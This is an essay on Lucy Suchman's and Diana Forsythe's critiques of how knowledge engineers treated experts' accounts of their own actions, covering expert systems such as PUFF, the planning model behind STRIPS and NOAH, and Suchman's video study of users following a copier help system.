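# Situated action and ethnographic critiques of how knowledge engineers used expert accounts

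## Expert systems, the interview method and the question it raised

An expert system is a program that applies specialist knowledge, usually encoded as if-then rules, to problems in a narrow field, such as diagnosing lung disease. University groups built early examples in the 1960s and 1970s, and companies took them up in the 1980s. Knowledge engineers got most of the knowledge by interviewing specialists, then encoded the answers. Lucy Suchman and Diana Forsythe, anthropologists who did research among computer scientists, disputed how the field of artificial intelligence (AI) used people's descriptions of their own actions.

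The dispute extends well beyond expert systems to any stated account, meaning a description an agent gives of its own action or reasoning. Such accounts include plans, interview answers, reports on finished work and the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Anyone who relies on one has to decide whether to treat it as the cause of what the agent does.

### What the rules looked like

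An invented example shows the step from speech to program. Suppose a mechanic tells an interviewer: "If it turns over but won't start, and there's petrol in it, I'd usually look at the ignition first." A knowledge engineer might encode the sentence like this:

IF the engine turns over, AND the engine does not start, AND the tank contains fuel, THEN the fault is in the ignition (certainty 0.7).

The rule is close to the mechanic's sentence, but the engineer made two decisions in writing it. The mechanic described where he looks first, and the engineer turned that into a claim about what is wrong with the car. The engineer also turned the mechanic's "usually" into a number.

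Rules in working systems were denser. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) described PUFF, a program his group at Stanford had built with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco to interpret breathing tests. The patient breathed through a tube connected to an instrument, and PUFF combined the measurements with a few items from the patient's record, such as age and smoking history, and printed a diagnosis in English. All of its knowledge about lung disease was contained in 55 rules.

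Rule 31 has four conditions. The airway obstruction and the defect in diffusion (the passage of gas between the lungs and the blood) must both be at least mild. The patient's total lung capacity must be at least 110 per cent of the predicted value. The share of that capacity remaining after a full breath out must be at least 10 points above its predicted value. If all four conditions hold, PUFF assigns a weight of 0.9 to the conclusion that the disease is emphysema and adds a prewritten sentence to its report.

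PUFF worked backwards from possible diagnoses. To determine whether a patient had emphysema, it searched for rules with emphysema in the THEN part, then checked each rule's conditions in the same way until it reached the instrument readings and the patient's record. The engineers took the software for this search from MYCIN, an earlier program on infectious diseases, and replaced its rules about infections with rules about lungs.

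### Why engineers interviewed, and what slowed them down

The reuse of MYCIN fitted a view that Feigenbaum and his colleagues had held since about 1970. In their experience, a program's power to solve problems came mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. Getting that knowledge was the hard part. No medical textbook contained PUFF's rules. They came from the partly private knowledge of one lung physiologist, so a new kind of worker sat down with him to get them. Donald Michie, another AI researcher, had called such work "epistemological engineering" in 1968, and Feigenbaum shortened the phrase to "knowledge engineering".

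Interviewing was one of several methods of knowledge acquisition, the work of obtaining the knowledge for an expert system. Hoffman, in *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, sorted the methods into three groups: analysis of the tasks that experts usually perform, interviews of various types, and contrived tasks that bring out an expert's reasoning without necessarily asking about it. Interviews had the advantage of needing no apparatus, and they produced sentences, which are already close in form to rules. *Interviewing for knowledge*, a short guide to technique for knowledge engineers, recommends structured sessions that move from general questions to specific ones, with the aim of obtaining complete, accurate and reliable knowledge.

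*Interviewing for knowledge*, a short article for knowledge engineers, recommends structured sessions that move from general to specific questions to obtain complete, accurate and reliable knowledge.

In practice, engineers combined interviews with testing. PUFF's engineers chose 100 cases to span the range of lung diseases, worked with the physiologist to draw rules from them, and tested the program on more cases as it grew. Feigenbaum reports that gaps and inconsistencies in the program's knowledge sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the expert, as did wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the existing rules. The expert had evidently left things out of his first statements.

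Feigenbaum had an explanation for this. He wrote of the expert, "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." This is usually called tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but do not, or cannot, put into words. A cyclist who stays upright without being able to explain how has knowledge of this kind. Feigenbaum thought that a patient second party could uncover the expert's private knowledge by working through many specific cases. If he was right, the remedy for a poor interview is a better one, but if some of the knowledge cannot be put into words, a more persistent interviewer may get longer accounts that still leave it out.

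Practitioners called knowledge acquisition a bottleneck because it held up the rest of the work. They could reuse an inference program in a new field, but every field needed its own rules, and those came slowly from people with little time to spare. PUFF was quick to build, taking under 50 hours of the expert's time and under 20 person-weeks of engineering. At the same rate, a system of 1,000 rules would still take around 900 hours with the expert and about seven years of one engineer's work. The textbook chapter *Learning linear causal models* adds that some tasks have no human expert to interview.

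Drawing on one company's experience, however, d'Agapeyeff wrote in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* that elicitation could be relatively simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. In *Knowledge Acquisition in the Development of a Large Expert System*, Prerau (1987) described the techniques behind COMPASS, a maintenance program for telephone exchanges. He warned that "knowledge acquisition is not a science" and that developers had to fit their methods to the people involved.

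Commercial hopes made the bottleneck urgent. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, reprinted a 1985 market projection in which yearly revenue from expert systems grew about two hundredfold between 1981 and 1990. When he and John Boose planned a workshop on knowledge acquisition for some 40 specialists in 1986, more than 400 people asked to attend. The industry never grew to the projected scale, but it did produce useful systems. At a fermentation plant of the drug company Eli Lilly, one system freed 40 hours of a specialist's month by taking over part of his job, after he was satisfied that it reliably reached the conclusions he would have drawn from the same data.

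Some builders doubted the premise of the interview. In *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, Stefik and Conway (1982) pointed out that the conventional approach assumed that the knowledge existed and that an engineer could find an expert who had it and could articulate it. Neither assumption strictly held in the design of large integrated circuits. Firms kept their methods secret, and four kinds of specialist divided the work. Most system architects could not understand a circuit layout, and most layout designers could not understand the function of the whole chip.

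Stefik and Conway responded by treating knowledge as something to design. They modeled this on the methods Conway had developed with Carver Mead, which let one person take a chip from architecture to layout. Rules built on such methods would not describe how the older specialists worked, but they could change how new designers worked.

### Suchman and Forsythe

Lucy Suchman worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), as did Stefik and Conway. She completed a doctorate in social and cultural anthropology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1984, with a study carried out at PARC. Xerox issued the text as a report, *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), and a book followed in 1987. In the book, she argues against the planning model, the view that acting purposefully means forming a plan and carrying it out. In *On rereading*, Duguid (2013) calls the book a landmark among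 principled challenges to the assumptions of AI and cognitive science. Suchman headed a research group on work practice and technology at PARC from 1989 to 2000, when she moved to Lancaster University. She published a second edition in 2007 under the title *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*.

Her approach rests on ethnomethodology, the branch of sociology that studies the methods by which people make their actions orderly and understandable to one another. For example, people at a bus stop form a queue without consulting a rulebook. They stand at a certain distance, face a certain way and ask "Are you waiting?", and these actions produce a queue that a newcomer can recognise. An ethnomethodologist studies how people do this, and would be interested in a written rule about queuing mainly for how people use it, for instance to complain about someone who pushes in.

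Diana Forsythe began her fieldwork in AI laboratories in the 1980s, studying how the people there understood knowledge and their own work. Her parents had worked in the field, and she wrote about studying it as their daughter. She died in 1997. David J. Hess edited her papers, several previously unpublished, into *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001). The volume includes Fleck's critical response, *Knowing Engineers?*, and her reply.

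Forsythe's method was ethnography, the study of a group by observing and taking part in its everyday life over a long period. An ethnographer in a laboratory attends meetings, eats lunch with the staff, asks naive questions and takes notes for months or years. She interviews people, as a knowledge engineer does, but she can also compare what they tell her with what she has watched them do. The method has its own weakness, since the notes depend on one observer's judgement and another observer might have recorded different things.

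### Three questions to ask of a stated account

Whether an account is "accurate" is too blunt a thing to ask. Three separate questions lie underneath.

A complete account of an action would mention everything that made a difference to it, and hardly any account does. How much a gap matters depends on how the account is used. A colleague can fill in what a specialist leaves unsaid, but a program can't, because it has only its rules.

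An expert's account can guide an action only if it is given before or during that action. An account given afterwards may still correctly identify what guided the action.

The question about cause is whether the behaviour would have differed if the content of the account had been different. For a plan, the test is to change the plan and watch what the agent does. Changing an explanation given afterwards would not alter past behaviour, so the test is instead to remove the factor it names in a similar case and see whether the behaviour changes.

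A man writes "milk, eggs, coffee" on a piece of paper and goes shopping. The list is a badly incomplete account of the trip, since it omits his route through the shop, the brands he prefers and the bread he picks up on the way to the till. But he wrote it beforehand, and it was a cause of what he bought, because if he had written "tea" he would have come home with tea.

At home, his wife asks why he chose that coffee, and he talks fluently about the roast, the price and the country of origin. This account is much fuller than the list, but it may still be wrong about the cause. Perhaps he took the packet nearest his hand and would have done so whatever its roast or price. A list written in advance may also have no effect on what he buys. If he buys the same three things every week out of habit and never looks at the paper, a list with "tea" on it would have made no difference.

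PUFF's builders tested it on 150 cases that they had not used to write the rules, and its diagnoses agreed with the physiologist's in roughly 90 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the disease and on how close a match they required. This is good evidence that the rules reached his conclusions, but much weaker evidence that he reached them by the same steps, because a different set of rules could produce the same diagnoses. An engineer can test whether the program relies on Rule 31 to diagnose emphysema by deleting the rule, running a case again and checking whether emphysema drops out of the report. An investigator cannot delete a rule from the physiologist's reasoning, and has to change the measurements in a case one at a time to see whether his diagnosis changes.

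## Suchman's argument that plans do not determine action

According to the planning model, people act as they do because they are carrying out a plan. In her 1985 report, Suchman argued that plans do not determine the course of action, mostly by showing how much a plan leaves out. But a plan could leave out a great deal and still be a cause of action, so her argument may show less than it first appears to.

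### The planning model

In the model, acting is a form of problem solving. Someone is in one state, wants to be in another, and has to find a series of actions that leads there. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which hold afterwards. Posting a letter requires a stamped letter and a postbox within reach, and its effect is that the letter is in the box. If the letter has no stamp, getting one becomes a subgoal with its own preconditions, such as having money.

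Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute began building Shakey, a robot based on this model, in the mid-1960s. They wanted it to find its way through a series of rooms, avoid obstacles and move objects between them. Its planning program, STRIPS, started from the goal and searched for actions that would achieve it. STRIPS then treated the preconditions of those actions as subgoals and repeated the search until it reached the robot's current state.

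Suppose a robot's goal is to get a box into the next room. It can do this by pushing the box through the doorway, but it has to be next to the box to push it, so reaching the box becomes a subgoal. If nothing stands in the way, the robot can go straight there, so the complete plan is to go to the box and then push it through the doorway.

A real robot can slip or bump into things, so a second program, PLANEX, monitored the plan's execution. Suchman points out that PLANEX inferred the robot's moves from the plan instead of observing them. Each time the system executed a step, PLANEX updated an internal model of Shakey's position as if the robot had made the corresponding move, and added a margin of error. The system used a camera to find Shakey's actual position only when the accumulated error grew large enough.

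Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH (1977), from the same institute, similarly relied on people's reports. It gave an apprentice one instruction at a time and asked whether the apprentice had finished. If the answer was yes, NOAH proceeded as if the apprentice had understood the instruction and carried it out. If an apprentice tightened the wrong bolt and answered "yes", the program's model of the machine would be wrong.

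Plans can control a robot's actions even if they do not control people's. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram claimed in 1960 that plans do control human action. They defined a plan as any process in an organism that can control the order in which it performs a sequence of operations, and they compared it to a computer program. Suchman complains that later writers were unclear about whether they meant this, sometimes using plans as a framework for describing action and sometimes writing as if plans were the mechanism that produced it.

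She thinks ordinary cases count against the claim about mechanism. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road does so on purpose, but nobody would normally say that he had formed a plan to brake. A defender of the model could reply that the planning was too quick or too deep for the driver to notice. But the defender could say the same of a blink, and then the model would no longer separate deliberate acts from reflexes.

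The AI researcher James Allen, who worked on programs that infer a person's plan from their actions, raised a further difficulty with the example of turning on a light. This usually means flipping a switch, but in a basement it may mean tightening the bulb, and in an old house it may mean hitting the wall. An observer who knows that someone intends to turn on the light still cannot predict which of these she will do, or tell from the lit bulb which she did.

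Allen's solution was to define the action by its result (the light was off before and on afterward) and to describe the methods separately. This is a sensible way to write a program, but for Suchman it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the person finds the method in a particular room with a faulty bulb.

### Two navigators

Suchman opens her report with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's comparison of European navigators with those of Truk, a group of islands in the western Pacific. The European draws a course on a chart according to general principles and spends the voyage keeping to it. If something unexpected happens, he alters the plan before responding. The Trukese navigator sets off towards an island and deals with conditions as they arise, using the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. He can point to the island at any moment,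 though he cannot describe his course.

Suchman argues that even the European navigator, who has a plan, acts as the Trukese navigator does: "the essential nature of situated action, however planned or unplanned, is Trukese". In her view, he too has to respond to the sea he is actually on. He differs in having a chart, which gives him a ready answer when someone asks how he steers.

A knowledge engineer who interviewed both men would get a full account from the European and almost nothing from the Trukese navigator. The engineer would be wrong to conclude that only the European had knowledge worth encoding, or that his chart contained everything he knew.

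Suchman draws on the philosopher and social psychologist George Herbert Mead to explain the gap between steering a course and describing it. Mead separated acting, which is improvised, from representing action, which includes both plans and later accounts. People have to make their actions an object of attention to describe them, and in Mead's view they can do this only before or after acting.

Suchman concedes that this part of Mead's theory is controversial and in some ways incoherent, and it does seem too strong. A learner driver who mutters "clutch down, into second" is describing the action while she performs it, although one could reply that each phrase comes just before its movement. Suchman needs only the weaker point that describing an action and performing it are different activities, so the relation between them is something to investigate.

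### Five propositions about situated action

Situated action is Suchman's term for action seen as depending in essential ways on its circumstances. She sets out this view in five propositions, which draw on ethnomethodology and on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's reading of Martin Heidegger.

1. Plans derive from action. People can walk across a room or drive a car without following stated rules, and rules for these skills are summaries that people make when they need to teach or repair them. Goals can come late too. Someone may recognise a situation as desirable only after arriving in it, then say that she was aiming for it all along.

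2. Deliberation begins when smooth activity runs into trouble. Hand a blind man a cane and he can tell you that it is light, smooth and about three feet long. When he walks with it he stops noticing the cane and notices the kerb. If it breaks, he has to think about it again, and that is when people start to formulate procedures.

3. People make situations into shared facts. Sociologists who followed Émile Durkheim treated social facts as external conditions to which individuals respond. Ethnomethodologists ask how people produce those facts. The queue at a bus stop is real enough to constrain a newcomer, but it lasts only as long as people keep standing in it.

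4. Language relies on circumstances that it does not describe. This is obvious for words such as "here" and "now", which philosophers call indexical. Suchman extends the point to all language in use, including instructions. Someone who reads "remove the cover" has to work out from the machine in front of her which part is the cover.

5. People therefore have to reach understanding afresh on each occasion, using what the occasion provides. She borrows an example from the linguist John Gumperz. One secretary asks another whether she will be there for the next ten minutes, and the other tells her to go ahead and take her break. Nobody had mentioned a break. Gumperz argues that a general rule for treating questions as requests would not tell the listener that this one was about a break.

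Suchman describes this as a reformulation of the problem and a research programme, more than a finished theory. That description is fair, because the propositions direct attention to how people use their surroundings but do not specify a mechanism, and a rival theory might explain the same examples.

### Vague beforehand, tidy afterwards

A woman might plan to cycle to her sister's house along the canal without deciding how hard to pedal or what to do if she meets a dog, because she doesn't know what she will meet. Suchman holds that this vagueness is useful. If the woman had settled every movement in advance, most of her decisions would soon be wrong.

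Suchman compares a plan to a map and contrasts both with a model in the strict sense. A model of a DNA molecule has parts that correspond to the parts of the molecule, arranged in the same relations. A map can omit most of the landscape because the traveller will have it in front of her, but she still has to work out for herself that the bridge ahead is the one on the map.

AI researchers who wanted machines to act by following plans treated the plans' vagueness as a defect and tried to fill in the missing detail. Suchman argued that they could not finish, because someone also has to interpret each added instruction in its circumstances.

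On the way, the cyclist swerves round a dog, walks her bicycle over a broken stretch of path and waits for an angler to lift his rod. When her sister asks how she came, she says, "Along the canal." This is true but leaves out her improvising. According to Suchman, accounts given afterwards systematically present the action as having followed the plan and omit the adjustments that made it possible to follow the plan.

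Some of Suchman's evidence concerns how people make sense of what others do. Charles Schmidt and colleagues (1978) studied how people work out another person's plan from a sequence of actions. Participants tended to adopt a single hypothesis and reorganise the events into "in order to" and "because" relations. When an action didn't fit, they tried to explain it away before reconsidering the plan. The researchers concluded that understanding action is simply a matter of recognising plans. Their findings fit Suchman's view at least as well, since people who explain away conflicting actions will find a plan whether or not one was followed.

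In a more extreme case, Harold Garfinkel, the founder of ethnomethodology, had students ask a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students still found advice in the answers. When an answer contradicted an earlier one, some students decided that the counsellor had changed his mind after learning more, and others decided that he had a deeper purpose.

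So people can produce a coherent account of an intention that did not exist. But the students were interpreting someone else, and had been told that he was giving them answers. The cyclist is describing her own trip and may know things about it that no observer does.

An account of work can also be tidy because someone expects it to be. Duguid describes Julian Orr's research on Xerox technicians, who appeared to repair machines according to their instructions because the company expected them to. But they had to improvise, because the instructions did not cover many of the faults they met. Appearing to follow the instructions hid how inadequate they were and what the technicians had learned by working around them.

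### Can the missing detail be written down?

An AI researcher could reply to the argument from vagueness that the cyclist's plan is only an abbreviation, and that the rest is background knowledge in her head, which a sufficiently patient person could write out. The philosopher Margaret Boden began such a list for buying bread: which bakers are open, how to get to the shop, enough grammar to speak to the baker and enough arithmetic to pay. Suchman observes that these lists are always partial, yet the people who write them present them as if only time and space prevented completion. She uses two examples to argue that the problem is more than a lack of time and space.

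In another exercise, Garfinkel asked students to write down a simple conversation on the left side of a page and, on the right side, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. The students asked how much he wanted. As he demanded more accuracy and clarity, the work became harder. Finally he told them to assume that he would know what the speakers had talked about only from reading literally what they wrote, and they gave up, complaining that the task was impossible.

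For example, the left side might read "Did you ring her?" The student writes on the right that the husband was asking whether his wife had telephoned his mother about Sunday. A literal reader needs to know what was happening on Sunday, so the student adds that they were expected for lunch. The reader then needs to know who expected them and why a telephone call was necessary. Each clarification needs clarifying in turn. Suchman concludes that the students were producing new descriptions as they went, rather than copying out an existing body of shared knowledge, and could have continued indefinitely.

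The exercise is good evidence that nobody can write a complete account of what a conversation meant, but weaker evidence about what was in the speakers' heads. A pocket calculator with an unlimited display could do endlessly many sums with a small program, and a person with a limited store of knowledge might likewise generate endless clarifications. The exercise therefore counts against the engineers' hope of listing the background facts one by one, but it does not rule out that something finite in the speakers produced both the conversation and the clarifications.

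In the other example, which comes from Dreyfus, a man dashes out of his office. He does not consciously think that the floor continues on the other side of the door, but if someone stops him and asks whether he believed it did, he has to say yes. Suchman takes this to show that people produce such background assumptions when they account for their actions. She sees no particular reason to think the assumption was part of the man's mental state beforehand, since the floor was there and he had no need to think about it.

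Dreyfus's example shows that the man's answer is a poor guide to what he was thinking, but Suchman's further step is less secure. A colleague could stop the man at the door by telling him, falsely, that builders had taken up the floor in the corridor. If builders really had taken it up without his knowledge, and the corridor was dark, he would charge out and fall. In both cases his behaviour depends on what he believes about the floor, even though his belief is false.

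Something about the man therefore affected what he did, even though he had not put it into words. It may have been a habit or an expectation built up by years of walking through doors, and "belief" may be a misleading name for it. Even if he composed his answer only when somebody asked, it still identifies, at least roughly, something his action depended on.

### Plans as resources

According to a University of Cologne website's summary of her book, Suchman believes that we fit our actions into a plan only when we have to account for them. On this common reading, a plan is an account that people give after they act.

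Suchman writes that people make representations of action both before and after acting, and she calls plans resources for practical deliberation, so her text does not support the reading that plans are only accounts given afterward. Her comparison of a plan with a map would make no sense if nobody used a plan until the journey was over. Duguid notes that major AI theorists, among them Herbert Simon and Alonso Vera, made the related mistake of thinking she offered situated action as an alternative to planning. He replies that she wanted to understand how people carry out plans in practice, which they do by interpreting them in the situation.

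Plans can direct action without specifying all of it, just as a traveller directs her steps by a map even if it leaves out most of the details of the walk. Suchman is partly responsible for the confusion on this point, because in one passage she writes that rationality does not direct situated action, but "anticipates action before the fact, and reconstructs it afterwards". Someone who read only that sentence could reasonably conclude that plans have no effect on action.

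A better statement of her position is the example of a canoeist about to go down some rapids. The example is usually attributed to *Plans and Situated Actions*, but the wording here comes from *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, an online collection of quotations. In that wording, the plan's purpose is to "orient you" so that you reach the best possible position from which to use your skills, not to get the canoe through the rapids. The canoeist may have decided on the bank to enter on the left, but once she is in the water, she depends on balance and quick reactions and has no time to consult a plan.

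### Is a vague plan still a cause?

A vague plan can still cause action, as the shopping list does. The canoeist would have entered on the right if she had decided to, and the cyclist would have taken the main road if she had planned to.

A plan's vagueness shows only that the plan did not fix every detail of the action. The cyclist's plan put her on the towpath, where she met the dog, but it does not explain why she swerved left instead of braking. Anyone who asks whether a plan caused an action has to say which feature of the action they mean, because a plan can cause someone to take a particular route and have almost no effect on how they steer.

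Suchman might answer that a plan does nothing until someone interprets it. That is correct, but the plan is still one of the causes of the action. A pianist has to interpret a score, which leaves much of the timing and touch to her, but if the composer had written a different note, she would have played a different note.

Suchman also does not deny that anticipation affects what people do. In analysing her recordings of people using a photocopier, she writes that projected outcomes are "a resource for constructing the action's course", because people judge whether they have acted correctly by comparing what happens with what they expected. If they had expected something else, they would sometimes have acted differently next, so the expectation is a partial cause in the ordinary sense, although she avoids the word "cause".

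Suchman makes a narrower claim about causes, that descriptions in terms of intention are not designed to pick out "relations of strict causality". If strict causality means that the plan fixes the whole course of the action, her argument succeeds, and it is a good argument against Miller, Galanter and Pribram, whose theory requires a plan to control the sequence of operations as a program does. The cyclist's plan could not have controlled a sequence that included a dog she had not foreseen.

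The argument is weaker against a planner who expects to revise. Suchman herself describes the planning model as allowing people to complete and modify their plans as they go. A defender could say that the cyclist formed a small plan to swerve when she saw the dog. Suchman responds that people improvise when they decide what matters in a situation, and that researchers had not found rules for doing this that did not depend on further improvising. This was a strong objection to the programs of the time, but it does not show that no program could do it, and defenders of symbolic AI later answered her with working programs.

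Suchman's more durable point may be about explanation. She argues that saying people act according to their plans restates the problem of how they manage to act sensibly in particular circumstances. "She planned to go along the canal" explains almost nothing to someone building a bicycle-riding robot, because nearly all the difficulty lies in staying upright and avoiding obstacles. But it may be all the explanation the cyclist's sister needs if she wants to know why the cyclist arrived with mud on her shoes.

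An observer also cannot use the argument from vagueness to identify a plan that has no effect, like the list of the man who shops out of habit. If the cyclist takes the canal every Sunday whatever she has planned, her plan is exactly as vague as one that did have an effect, so an observer could not tell from the plan whether it affected her route.

The examples, philosophical argument and Garfinkel's exercises in Suchman's theoretical chapters support her claim that a plan leaves the course of action open. The chapters do not test whether changing a plan changes the action, and how much difference a particular plan makes must be determined case by case.

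### What she clarified in 2007

Suchman left the original text almost unchanged in the second edition. She wanted to preserve an argument made at a particular moment in the history of AI, and she thought it still held. She added new chapters around the original text, and footnotes that mainly clarify wording that had caused problems she had not foreseen.

Suchman's short restatement of her main point is more careful than some of the original sentences. She writes that prescriptive representations presuppose forms of action that they cannot fully specify. The instruction to fry onions until soft, for example, presupposes a cook who can recognise softness. This claim concerns what plans depend on and omit, and it is compatible with plans causing action. She also makes clear that plans belong to a much larger class, and she devotes a new chapter to plans, scripts and "other ordering devices".

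Suchman also qualified the idea of the situation. In a footnote to her 1985 report, she defined the situation of an utterance as the circumstances in which someone produces or interprets it. Elsewhere in the report she contrasted representations of a situation with the action's "actual circumstances", which can suggest that the circumstances are fixed before the actor arrives. In the 2007 edition she describes conversation as strongly situated in the circumstances at hand, and adds in brackets that the conversation itself determines the bounds and relevance of those circumstances. Here she is applying her own third proposition, that people make situations into shared facts, more than changing her mind.

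The qualification makes it harder to separate plans from situations. A sign reading "Towpath closed" is an obstacle for a woman who plans to cycle along the canal, but it does not matter to someone who plans to go by road. The sign's relevance depends partly on the plan, so a plan can influence action by affecting which circumstances a person has to deal with, as well as by suggesting what to do. An investigator could not change the cyclist's plan without also changing her situation in Suchman's sense, even if the sign, the dog and the path stayed the same, because the new plan would change which of them mattered to her.

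## Video observation of people using a photocopier with an expert help system

To compare a plan with what people do, an investigator needs to know exactly what the plan is. Suchman met this requirement by studying a photocopier with a computer program that instructed people in its use. The plan was written into the program, so she could compare it with recordings of people who were supposed to be following it.

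### Why she filmed people making copies

The staff who supported one of Xerox's large copiers had reported that users found it "too complicated". They gave no details, and the complaint puzzled the machine's designers, since even the most complex photocopier is a fairly simple device. Suchman spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users work from written instructions. They were visibly confused, and she could not tell what was going wrong. She concluded that the complaint was justified and that she would need a videotape to explain it.

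By early 1983, researchers at PARC had a program meant to help such users. Fikes (1983) described it in *The Bluebonnet Expert Help System*, a set of slides for a talk, as a help system for the Xerox 8200 copier. Richard Fikes had earlier helped to write STRIPS, the planning program for the robot Shakey. Suchman's report does not name the system she studied, but it was almost certainly this one, because the steps printed in her report closely match those in the slides. The slides also credit an analysis of inexperienced users by Suchman and a colleague, Henderson, so her earlier work had helped to shape the system. She wrote that she wanted to see how far the system could succeed with its premises about purposeful action, not to criticise this particular design.

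### From a form to a plan

Fikes thought that the copier's ordinary control panel required too much knowledge of the machine. His program asked the user only about the original and the copies she wanted: whether the original was bound, whether she wanted both sides copied, how many copies she needed and so on. Her answers made up a job specification, from which the program worked out the mechanical details. For example, if the original was bound and she could not take it apart, she had to copy it on the glass.

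The job specification determined the plan. If someone wanted two-sided copies of a journal, the plan had two stages, because the copier could make two-sided copies only from loose sheets in its automatic feeder. The user first copied each page on the glass to make one master copy on loose sheets. She then put the master in the feeder, and the copier made the copies she had asked for.

The program displayed the plan as a series of instructions. Its designers reasoned that a user who was following the instructions was following the plan, which let the program use the plan to interpret what she did.

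The help system had little information about what the user was doing. Sensors detected some changes in the copier's state, such as a cover closing or a sheet entering the feeder, and the program registered what the user selected on the screen. Fikes lists 93 items of information about the state of the machine, but only four about progress through the plan. The program could not detect whether there was a page on the glass. It treated a closed cover as a sign that the user had put a page under it and was ready to print.

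The procedure for copying the first page of a bound document had six steps:

1. Set the control panel.
2. Instruct the user to raise the feeder, which exposes the glass.
3. Instruct the user to place the original on the glass and slide a cover over it.
4. Make the copier ready.
5. Instruct the user to press Start.
6. Complete the printing.

The program began at the last step, step 6. If the copier was not printing, it went back to step 5, which required the panel to be set, the feeder raised, the cover closed and the copier ready. Each condition was linked to the step that would satisfy it. If the cover was open, for instance, the program went to step 3 and displayed that instruction. Whenever the user changed the copier's state, the program ran the check again from step 6. PUFF had searched backwards from a possible diagnosis in much the same way.

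This method let the program skip instructions that the user no longer needed. One pair discovered that the pages of their original were larger than standard paper, so they went back to the form and asked for a reduction. Because the original was still on the glass with the cover closed, the program skipped the instructions for placing it there and displayed the Start button, as one of them had predicted. The program had no record of their earlier actions, but this time the current state of the machine was enough to select the right instruction.

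### Who took part and what the transcripts separated

Suchman chose first-time users because the designers meant the system to be usable without any introduction. She gave them tasks that had caused new users trouble in offices, such as making two-sided copies of a bound document, and then did not intervene. She called this "a sort of uncontrolled experimentation". In describing her method, she does not say how many people took part, how many sessions there were, or how long they lasted. The excerpts she prints carry eight tape numbers, but some exchanges appear under two numbers, so the excerpts seem to come from only a handful of sessions.

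Some people worked in pairs, which she encouraged. Two people sharing a simple machine have to tell each other what they think is happening and what to do next, so they produce a commentary without a researcher asking for one. She acknowledged, but set aside, the limitation that people also talk in order to work together. Someone might sound surer of an idea than they were to get their partner to try it.

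Suchman divided each transcript into four columns. The first held everything the users said and did that the machine could not detect, including reading aloud, pointing and arguing. The second held the few actions it could detect. The third held what the machine displayed or did in return, and the fourth held the designer's rationale for that response.

If a user asked "Is this the cover?" and closed the wrong part, for example, her question went in the first column and the closing went in the second. A reader of all four columns could see both that she was unsure and why the program responded as if she knew what she was doing.

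### Her case against interview reports

Suchman ruled out basing the study on interviews, invented examples or handwritten observations because all three give the researcher circumstances that somebody has imagined or remembered. She wanted to study the fleeting circumstances that people rely on when they act but routinely leave out when they describe their actions. She also wanted to examine how descriptions relate to actions, which a researcher cannot do with descriptions alone.

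She illustrates the problem with a story from the philosopher John Searle, who took it from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he takes. They leave with identical lists. If the detective realises that the man bought pork chops instead of bacon, he can correct the error by changing his own list, but the man cannot correct his mistake by crossing out "bacon" when he gets home.

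Searle was interested in how the two lists differ in function, but Suchman points out that neither describes how the man did his shopping. A detective told to list purchases will return with a list of purchases, whatever else happened. Similarly, a knowledge engineer who asks a specialist for rules risks getting only rules, whatever else the specialist's work involves.

Her argument is strong for the kind of error she studied. Several users closed the wrong part of the copier and believed they had followed the instruction. In an interview, they would probably have said that they slid the cover over the original, as the display told them to, and nobody would have known there was a mistake to ask about.

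The argument is weaker as a general case against asking people questions. Suchman calls the users' talk the richest source of information available to her, and it too consists of people's accounts of what they are doing. These accounts are better evidence than an interview because the users gave them while acting, and she could check them against a recording. But the recording did not show why two users ignored an instruction. Suchman inferred that earlier experience had given them a fixed idea of how to proceed, which she could have checked by asking them afterwards which copiers they had used.

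### Jean and her partner try again

One pair, Jean and a partner unnamed in the transcript, wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. They had already copied it page by page to make the loose master, but the finished copies came out with the pages in the wrong order. The program could not detect this because it had no access to what was on the pages. The pair decided to run the job again, left the form as it was, with the original described as bound, and told the program to proceed.

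Jean's partner expected the Start button to appear, but the display showed the instruction to raise the feeder. That instruction belonged to the first stage of the plan, which they had already finished. The partner thought the program would go on "after it realizes that we've done all that", so they waited.

After eight seconds, Jean suggested that they might need to change the task description, and her partner selected "Change". When the form appeared, Jean decided against it, and they selected "Proceed" without altering anything. The program selected the same plan and soon displayed the same instruction.

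Jean then proposed a trick, which was to lift the feeder and put it down again. "Maybe it'll think we're done," she said. When she lifted it, the display advanced to the instruction to place the original and close the cover. When she lowered it, the display returned to the instruction to raise it. "It did something," she said, laughing. According to Suchman, the trick would have worked if Jean had opened and closed the small sliding cover instead of the whole feeder.

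Jean realized from the returning instruction that the program was still treating the original as bound, although they now had loose sheets. She suggested going back to the form and answering "no" to the question about binding. "Not anymore," her partner agreed. They changed that one answer, and the program selected the plan for an unbound document.

From the eight-second wait onwards, the second column of the transcript contains only seven events: the pair selected "Change" and "Proceed", opened and closed the feeder, then selected "Change", "No" and "Proceed". Everything that would explain these events is in the first column. The pair's original description was still true of the job as a whole but no longer fitted the stage they had reached.

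Changing the answer about binding changed the program's behaviour, which is good evidence that the job specification was one of its causes. The plan the program selected was not guiding the pair. They had moved on to the second stage, and for several minutes they spent most of their turns looking for a way to get the program to advance to it too.

### How users interpreted the display

Suchman found that users brought expectations from conversation to the machine. If a new instruction appeared after they did something, they took this to mean they had acted correctly. If nothing happened, they assumed their action was incomplete. If the same instruction appeared again, they thought they should either repeat the action or correct it.

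These expectations often worked. One pair read the instruction to remove copies from the output tray and took the papers out of the feeder by mistake. Nothing happened for 15 seconds, so they looked again and found the right tray.

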